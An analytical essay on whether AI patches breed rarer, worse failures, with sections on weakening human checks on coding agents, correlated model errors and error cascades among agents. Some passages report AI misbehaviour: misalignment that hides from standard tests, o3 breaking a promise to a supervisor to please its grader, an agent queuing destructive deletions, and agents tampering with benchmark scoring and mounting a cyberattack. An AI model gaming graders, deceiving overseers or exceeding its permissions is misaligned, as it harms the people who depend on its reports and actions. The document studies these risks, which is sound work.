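Self-organized criticality (SOC) predicts more large failures only if something builds up while small ones are absent, or if people use up a safety margin. In an AI system, the fault itself doesn't build up. For example, a coding agent, which writes programs and runs commands by itself, doesn't become more likely to delete the wrong file because it went a day without doing so.

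Any build-up has to happen among the people around the model. Users may stop checking, or lose the skill to check well. Developers may lose the signs that would have led them to a deeper fault. A simple formula helps to show what is at stake:

severe failures per month = N × a × (1 − c)

A patch lowers the average number of dangerous actions an agent attempts per task, but growing trust leads people to give the agent more tasks and may reduce the fraction of dangerous actions that checks stop. If a patch halves the dangerous actions per task and people then use the agent twice as much, they have as many severe failures per month as before the patch. If they also drop a check that used to stop half of the dangerous actions, they have twice as many.

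The formula also gives an upper limit on the harm from losing a check. Losing one multiplies severe failures by 1/(1 − c), which is large for a good check and close to 1 for a poor one.

### Autonomy and checking

The best public data on users' trust come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. A typical stretch of work still lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed.

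When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures are consistent with the patching cycle, in which people watch less closely as common faults are fixed, but also with staff staying just as watchful and having less to correct.

Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent but do it differently, letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This works when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but not when it deletes something in a fraction of a second.

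Many companies have been more cautious. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The paper also describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that based its review rate on average accuracy alone would review too much or too little of at least one system's work.

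The number of users would grow even if every user stayed equally careful. Anthropic reports that the share of software projects on GitHub that show coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026.

None of these figures shows that people check less because errors have become rarer, but an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It gave 36 people six programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in some it failed the visible tests, and in some it passed them but contained a hidden defect. Participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task.

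If that result holds up, a visible failure makes people more careful for about one task. But the 11 cases came from only six participants, and overall, participants caught hidden defects about equally often before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%). The finding about confidence is based on more cases. Participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect.

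*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a similar tendency in an AI reviewer, which checked more of a draft when the experimenters truthfully told it that errors were more common. People also take shortcuts that can easily miss hidden defects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

### How much protection do the old checks give?

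Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is expected, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. To find out how well people review single commands, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous one. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous requests overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

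With c at 0.136, removing human approval would increase severe failures by only about 16%. A patch that made dangerous actions 14% rarer would offset that increase. The testers knew they were in a test environment and had none of their own work to lose, so people probably do better on real projects. Even so, a check that people perform dozens of times a day seems to provide a much smaller safety margin than its designers intended.

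Anthropic's automatic check, which reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands and did no worse in long sessions. If it does as well in practice, users can give the agent more autonomy and still have a larger safety margin than before. They would also come to depend on the check, because losing it would multiply severe failures by about nine. Anthropic sells the product and designed the comparison, but the difference is large.

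The closest thing in these data to dead wood building up in a forest is the permission rules in users' settings. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules cover practically any command. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule that someone writes for one task stays in force for later models and riskier projects. However, these rules are easier to remove than dead wood, and the automatic check ignores the broadest ones while it is running.

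### Doctors who worked with AI

People who rely on AI might also become worse at doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021 (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after.

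In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues then followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, counting polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas.

| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after working with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
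| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The margins of error for both Norwegian groups exclude a fall that large, but a fall of about 15% would be compatible with both studies. The Norwegian trial might also have missed a loss that affects mainly the smallest growths. And since the AI didn't help the experienced doctors in that trial, they may never have relied on it.

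The Polish result has other possible explanations. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Sánchez's 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, rates the finding as only a "signal" and doesn't include the Norwegian trial. An editorial on another study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

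Even taken at face value, the Polish study is evidence about common misses. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), and they found cancer in 8 of 648 examinations, compared with 6 of 795 before. There is no sign of a rise in missed cancers, but the numbers are far too small to rule one out.

AI also has benefits to weigh against any loss. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If a hospital gained those 8 percentage points whenever the AI was on and lost the 6 points seen in Poland whenever it was off, it would still find more adenomas overall as long as the AI was on for more than about 43% of examinations.

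How well people catch the AI's mistakes while using it matters more for rare failures. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers looked at scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers still had their skill, since they did well whenever the prompts were absent, but with the prompts they were a much weaker backup when the AI missed a cancer. The experiment was small and used an unusually high proportion of AI errors, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is unknown.

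For programmers, the evidence of skill loss is so far little more than testimony. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that "my coding skills are getting rusty". Skill does seem to matter for checking. In the same team's experiment, beginners caught 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

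### Fixes that hide the cause

A patch may also remove the visible sign of a fault and leave its cause in place. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to repair a version of GPT-4o that had learned to misbehave broadly from examples of insecure code, using 10,000 examples of helpful and honest answers. Bad answers almost disappeared on the standard test questions. They were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the researchers asked for answers formatted as code, which resembled the bad training data.

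The gap was much wider when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of those with the code format. A developer who ran only the standard test would have passed the model.

But the fixes Dubiński and colleagues tested often reduced bad answers under the unusual prompts too, though not to zero. The developer ends up with a safer model and a less informative test. The remaining fault becomes more dangerous if people trust the clean test results and give the model more responsibility, but staying hidden doesn't make the fault itself worse.

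Reward-seeking could make the problem harder. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) measured this tendency in OpenAI's o3 by changing what the model believed. The researchers trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

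| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other version when it believed the grader wanted honesty, but far less honest when it didn't. An ordinary test that clearly rewarded honesty would have wrongly ranked the late version as more honest.

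Højmark and colleagues argue that training such a model against a fault may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards in that setting. They cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which training against misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. However, these versions of o3 had no safety training, and the researchers didn't patch them and then look for worse faults. Their results make it plausible that a patch can hide a fault's cause, but don't show how often this happens.

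### Why a patch often prevents worse faults too

Many severe faults in AI systems have the same causes as mild ones. For example, training a model on insecure code can lead it both to write insecure programs and to misbehave more broadly. A developer who removes the insecure examples prevents both problems, but removing only some of them may not be enough. In GPT-4o, cutting insecure code from 90% of the training mix to 20% lowered the rate of bad answers under the code format only from 25.0% to 22.3%.

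Fixes to filters can also carry over to new cases. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's automatic check, reported cases it had missed, and tested it again after Anthropic improved it. On cases Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original missed 12 cases in 100, the improved check would catch about six of those 12 and miss about two that the original caught. The transfer of protection that HOT describes did occur here, but the loss was smaller than the gain.

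Results from real use also favour the fix. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The automatic check did better at every level of severity, so there is no sign that it reduced mild harm while increasing severe harm. These figures cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

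### Where the two theories give different advice

A developer guided by SOC would worry most about the period after a patch when nothing seems to go wrong and people give up their safety margin. The developer would keep the agent's autonomy at its old level for a while and increase it only if the checks were still working. Because small failures keep people alert, the developer would tolerate harmless ones or provoke them in a safe setting, much as Google does with its planned outages.

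HOT gives no reason to leave any small failure unfixed. A developer guided by HOT would test far beyond the faults users have reported, give rare and severe ones more weight than their frequency suggests, and accept somewhat worse average performance in return.

Both developers would keep a margin, but they would disagree about when it matters most. If an agent has just been patched and goes on doing the same work, SOC gives a reason to delay granting it more autonomy, but HOT does not. If an agent with a long clean record gets access to a company's databases, the developer guided by HOT would be alarmed, because the record covers only the old kind of work. The developer guided by SOC might be satisfied if people were still checking as carefully as ever.

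Rehearsing familiar failures and searching for unfamiliar ones would also compete for the same testing budget. Rehearsal keeps users in practice, but it prepares them even better for the faults they already expect. Searching for unfamiliar failures does little to keep the agent's daily users alert.

### A coding agent that deletes files

Suppose users complain that a coding agent deletes files it mistakes for leftovers. In 100,000 tasks a month, it deletes 1,000 files that users can easily replace and tries to delete 20 that exist nowhere else. Users stop half of these attempts, so they lose 10 irreplaceable files a month. The developer retrains the agent on the complaints, which prevents 90% of the harmless deletions but only half of the dangerous attempts, because most complaints were about the harmless deletions.

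| Situation | Tasks per month | Dangerous attempts | Fraction stopped | Irreplaceable files lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 100,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| After the patch, same use | 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Users check less | 100,000 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Users check less and use doubles | 200,000 | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| The same, with an automatic check | 200,000 | 20 | 90% | 2 |

In the fourth row, the agent is still slightly safer per task than before the patch, but users lose almost twice as many irreplaceable files each month. Following SOC's advice to hold back autonomy would have kept them in the second row. Staying there is worth a delay in granting more autonomy, at least until an automatic check is ready.

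Tolerating some harmless deletions is a poor policy for this agent. Deleting a temporary file doesn't remove anything that could cause a worse deletion, so the only benefit would be to keep users alert. Before the patch, users saw a wrong deletion about once in 100 tasks. If one correct task is enough to make people careless, as the small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests, the agent would have to fail at a large share of its tasks to keep them careful. Having users practice on planted deletions in a disposable copy of a project does less damage, but the effect may fade just as fast.

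Following HOT leads to more useful work. All the complaints involve ordinary project folders, so the developer should also test shared drives, databases and folders where two programs are working at once. When comparing two versions of the patch, the developer could give one irreplaceable file the same weight as 1,000 temporary ones. A version that prevented 80% of both kinds of deletion would then score much better than the one in the table, although users would see twice as many harmless deletions and might complain more.

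Giving up some performance is sensible too, but the developer has to choose carefully which part. Asking the user before every deletion would slow the agent down and add to the requests that people approve out of habit. A better option would be for the agent to move files to a holding area for a month instead of deleting them. This uses more storage, but it makes a mistaken deletion a mild failure instead of a severe one, whatever caused it, and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In a related change, Anthropic's automatic check now looks for unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

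A holding area wouldn't cover everything. In one incident at Anthropic, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automatic check stopped it. For actions like these, which no holding area can undo, the developer should still require human approval and keep the requests rare enough for people to read them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

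The developer should record both the files that users lost and the dangerous attempts that a check stopped, and use both to decide when the agent can have more autonomy. With only five lost files a month, a change in the rate would take a long time to detect. A drop could also mean that the checks happened to stop a larger share of the dangerous attempts that month, not that the agent had improved.

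## Populations of AI agents that share the same fixes

A patch to a widely used agent reaches every copy at about the same time, and these copies increasingly work together. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) recount in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised joint projects to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

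Suppose ten agents check one another's work, so that serious harm occurs only if all ten fail on the same task. If each agent independently fails on 10% of tasks, all ten fail together once in ten billion tasks. If a shared patch then cuts each agent's failure rate to 1% but makes them all fail on the same tasks, all ten fail together once in a hundred tasks.

Real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that on a fraction ρ of tasks the agents all succeed or all fail, and on the rest they are independent. The correlation between any two agents' failures is then ρ, and if each agent fails with probability p,

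P(all ten fail) = ρp + (1 − ρ)p¹⁰

| Situation | Each agent fails | At least one fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch, independent | 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| After, independent | 1% | 10% | Practically never |
| After, correlation 0.1, agents act as one on a tenth of tasks | 1% | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| After, correlation 0.1, tasks vary gradually in difficulty | 1% | 7% | 1 in 3.8 million |
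| After, failures always coincide | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

The third and fourth rows have the same correlation, but in the fourth, very few tasks are hard enough that every agent fails. The correlation between pairs of agents is therefore a poor guide to how often all of them fail at once. The calculation assumes that the failure rate follows a beta distribution across tasks.

In every row after the patch, the agents make a tenth as many mistakes in total. The patch therefore does net harm only if the agents were backing one another up, or if ten failures at once do far more damage than ten separate ones, as with sandpile cascades.

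The example also makes the unpatched agents look better than they are, because ten copies of one model share its weaknesses before any patch. A fair test would measure how correlated their failures are before and after the patch, but researchers have mostly compared different models with one another.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying agents from several developers may not make their failures independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models and thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

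More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the larger leaderboard, the company mattered slightly more than accuracy.

Models that make the same errors are worse at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it overrated the models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

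*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone and still finds that models' errors become more similar as the models improve. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so similar final stages of training may make models fail alike. This is the closest these studies come to evidence about shared fixes.

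Some of the agreement may come from the questions. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors falls on questions with a misleading option or a wrong official answer. Forecasts of real events avoid the problem of wrong official answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

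*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on 1.6% of its questions, or about one in 60, no model answered correctly. If 15 independent models were each wrong half the time, they would all fail on only about one question in 33,000.

### A market full of similar traders

In some systems the agents' actions add up instead of backing one another up. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this in a simulated market. They separated each AI trader's actions into a part that pushed the price towards its true value and a remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between traders, the variance of its average over N traders is

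(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of traders grows, but the second doesn't. In a test of seven models, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so ρ was about one half. Ten such traders would bring the variance down to about 0.011, and adding more could not bring it below 0.010. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly argues, from models with invented parameters, that redundancy and error detection reduce only the part of the risk that agents don't share.

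Ross and colleagues found higher correlations between more capable models. They found no significant difference between pairs of models from the same company and other pairs, but only a handful of their 21 pairs came from the same company, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

The researchers then let AI traders gradually replace traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share grew. In another version, every AI trader read the same false commentary, which claimed that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. As the AI traders' share grew, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in a market without them.

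So the same traders reduced ordinary errors but made a shared error much worse. The simulation shows how bad a shared error can get, but not how often one would occur, because the researchers supplied the false commentary in every round. Each market also contained copies of only one model, and the researchers ran each setting only three times.

### Errors that spread between agents

Agents can also fail together by building on one another's mistakes. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built teams of agents using six popular frameworks and planted a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, including, in some teams, agents whose job was to review the work.

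How far an error spread depended on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent reached the whole team. An error planted in an outlying agent reached about 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in the other.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found that teams resisted isolated errors much better. They gave false information to teams that answered questions using Wikipedia articles, and tried six ways of organising a team. Accuracy fell by an average of 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received the same false information, but by only about 2–4 points when one agent received it. The other agents still had the correct text and could notice the mistake, whereas the agents in Xie and colleagues' teams may have had nothing that contradicted the notice.

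A third study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, led by a different Kim), compared 260 combinations of model, task and team design. By their measure, errors grew 17.2 times relative to a single agent when team members worked separately and nobody checked the results, and 4.4 times when a central agent checked them. This measure did not predict a team's performance once they had allowed for other features of its coordination. They also didn't separate small failures from large ones.

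A central checker could make small cascades rarer but leave the team exposed to a large one. It can stop many errors that begin in outlying agents, but an error of its own may spread to every agent, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Neither study tested this trade-off directly.

To contain an error, a system must act on it as well as detect it. In further tests with planted errors, Xie and colleagues' complete protective system kept the final result clean in 89–94% of runs on average, depending on how thoroughly it checked. A version that could not block false claims or send them back kept it clean in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% without any protection.

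### Load, capacity and dissipation among agents

None of this is a sandpile effect, which requires something to build up when small failures don't occur. In a network of agents, the load could be uncorrected errors in shared notes, files and messages. Capacity would be the amount of false material an agent can encounter before relying on it, and dissipation would be correcting or deleting errors.

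Researchers have measured dissipation most directly. In teams without a central agent, Xie and colleagues estimated that an agent relying on the planted error had a 37% chance per round of passing it to each neighbour and a 2.5% chance of dropping it. By their criterion, an error initially spreads if the passing rate, multiplied by a measure of how connected the team is, exceeds the dropping rate. That measure is at least 1 if messages can travel back to the sender, so the product is at least about 15 times the dropping rate. A self-organized system should settle near the critical point, where the two are equal, but these teams were far above it.

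Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents that had already agreed on a convention, using rules of behaviour taken from four language models, then added agents that always used a different one. On their most uneven network, the added agents typically had to make up 16% of the population to win over the rest when placed at random, compared with 3% in the best-connected positions and 35% in the least-connected. A population can therefore absorb many scattered deviations and still be vulnerable to a few in well-connected positions.

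Load is the least understood of the three. Song and Cai (2026), in *World Model Science*, looked for self-organized criticality in single agents working on long tasks. They tracked how far each agent's picture of the task drifted from the truth, and counted each unbroken run of badly wrong steps as a cascade. Longer tasks allowed larger cascades, and in a customer-service test, cascade sizes had a heavy tail with a cutoff.

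When Song and Cai added pressure artificially, it predicted collapse almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.5. Pressure that arose naturally scored only 0.62, and task difficulty predicted later errors about as well. If load inside the agent were driving failures, natural pressure should have predicted them better. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence doesn't support a universal or sharply defined critical regime.

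Cascades in larger groups also have heavy tails. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) recorded about 1.5 million interactions in groups of 8 to 512 agents. The number of steps that followed an initial claim fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.2 and a cutoff. Doubling the number of agents made the largest cascades about 80% larger, although bigger groups also received bigger workloads.

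These cascades consisted of work such as delegating, revising and objecting, and many were useful. Of the runs with very intense cascades, 68% failed. But Venkatesh and Cui attribute the power law to agents' tendency to return to claims that have already attracted attention, a mechanism that requires no stored load.

A sandpile effect is most plausible where agents keep notes that later agents read. If people clean up these notes only after a visible failure, a patch that helps agents work around a bad note would prevent the small failure but leave the note for others to build on. A patch that stops agents from writing bad notes would reduce the number that accumulate. Researchers could test this by running two populations for thousands of tasks, removing the bad notes behind every small error in one and only working around them in the other. If the sandpile account is right, errors would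 take over the second population more often, after a delay.

### The case for shared patches

Sharing a model also lets developers find and remove its faults quickly. Suppose 1,000 agents each do 10 tasks a day, and a fault appears once in 10,000 tasks. If all the agents run on one model, the fault appears about once a day, and one patch removes it everywhere. If they are split evenly across 100 models, each with its own equally rare fault, each fault appears about once every 100 days, and removing them all takes 100 patches.

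Using more models can also mean using worse ones. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse because the models shared many errors and the weaker ones added mistakes that the best model would not have made.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the objections to using a single algorithm for all decisions of one kind, such as hiring. They warn against a quick analogy with farming, where planting only one crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. They doubt that a single algorithm makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere.

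Using different models may provide less independence than its supporters hope. In a hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants still got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of the agreement between firms is reasonable, since some applicants suit a job better than others.

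These replies work best for faults that strike different agents at different times, because the developer has a chance to protect the rest after the first few failures. They work less well when one event triggers the fault in every agent at once, as the false commentary did in the simulated market, because the other agents have already failed by the time anyone sees the first failure.

A developer can keep much of the speed of shared patches by sending each one to a tenth of the agents first. If the patch causes a new fault that shows up within days, the other nine tenths never receive it. The delay does little harm when the old fault is mild, but more when it is severe. But a new fault that only a rare event can trigger would probably not show up during the trial, and the developer would then send the patch to all the agents.
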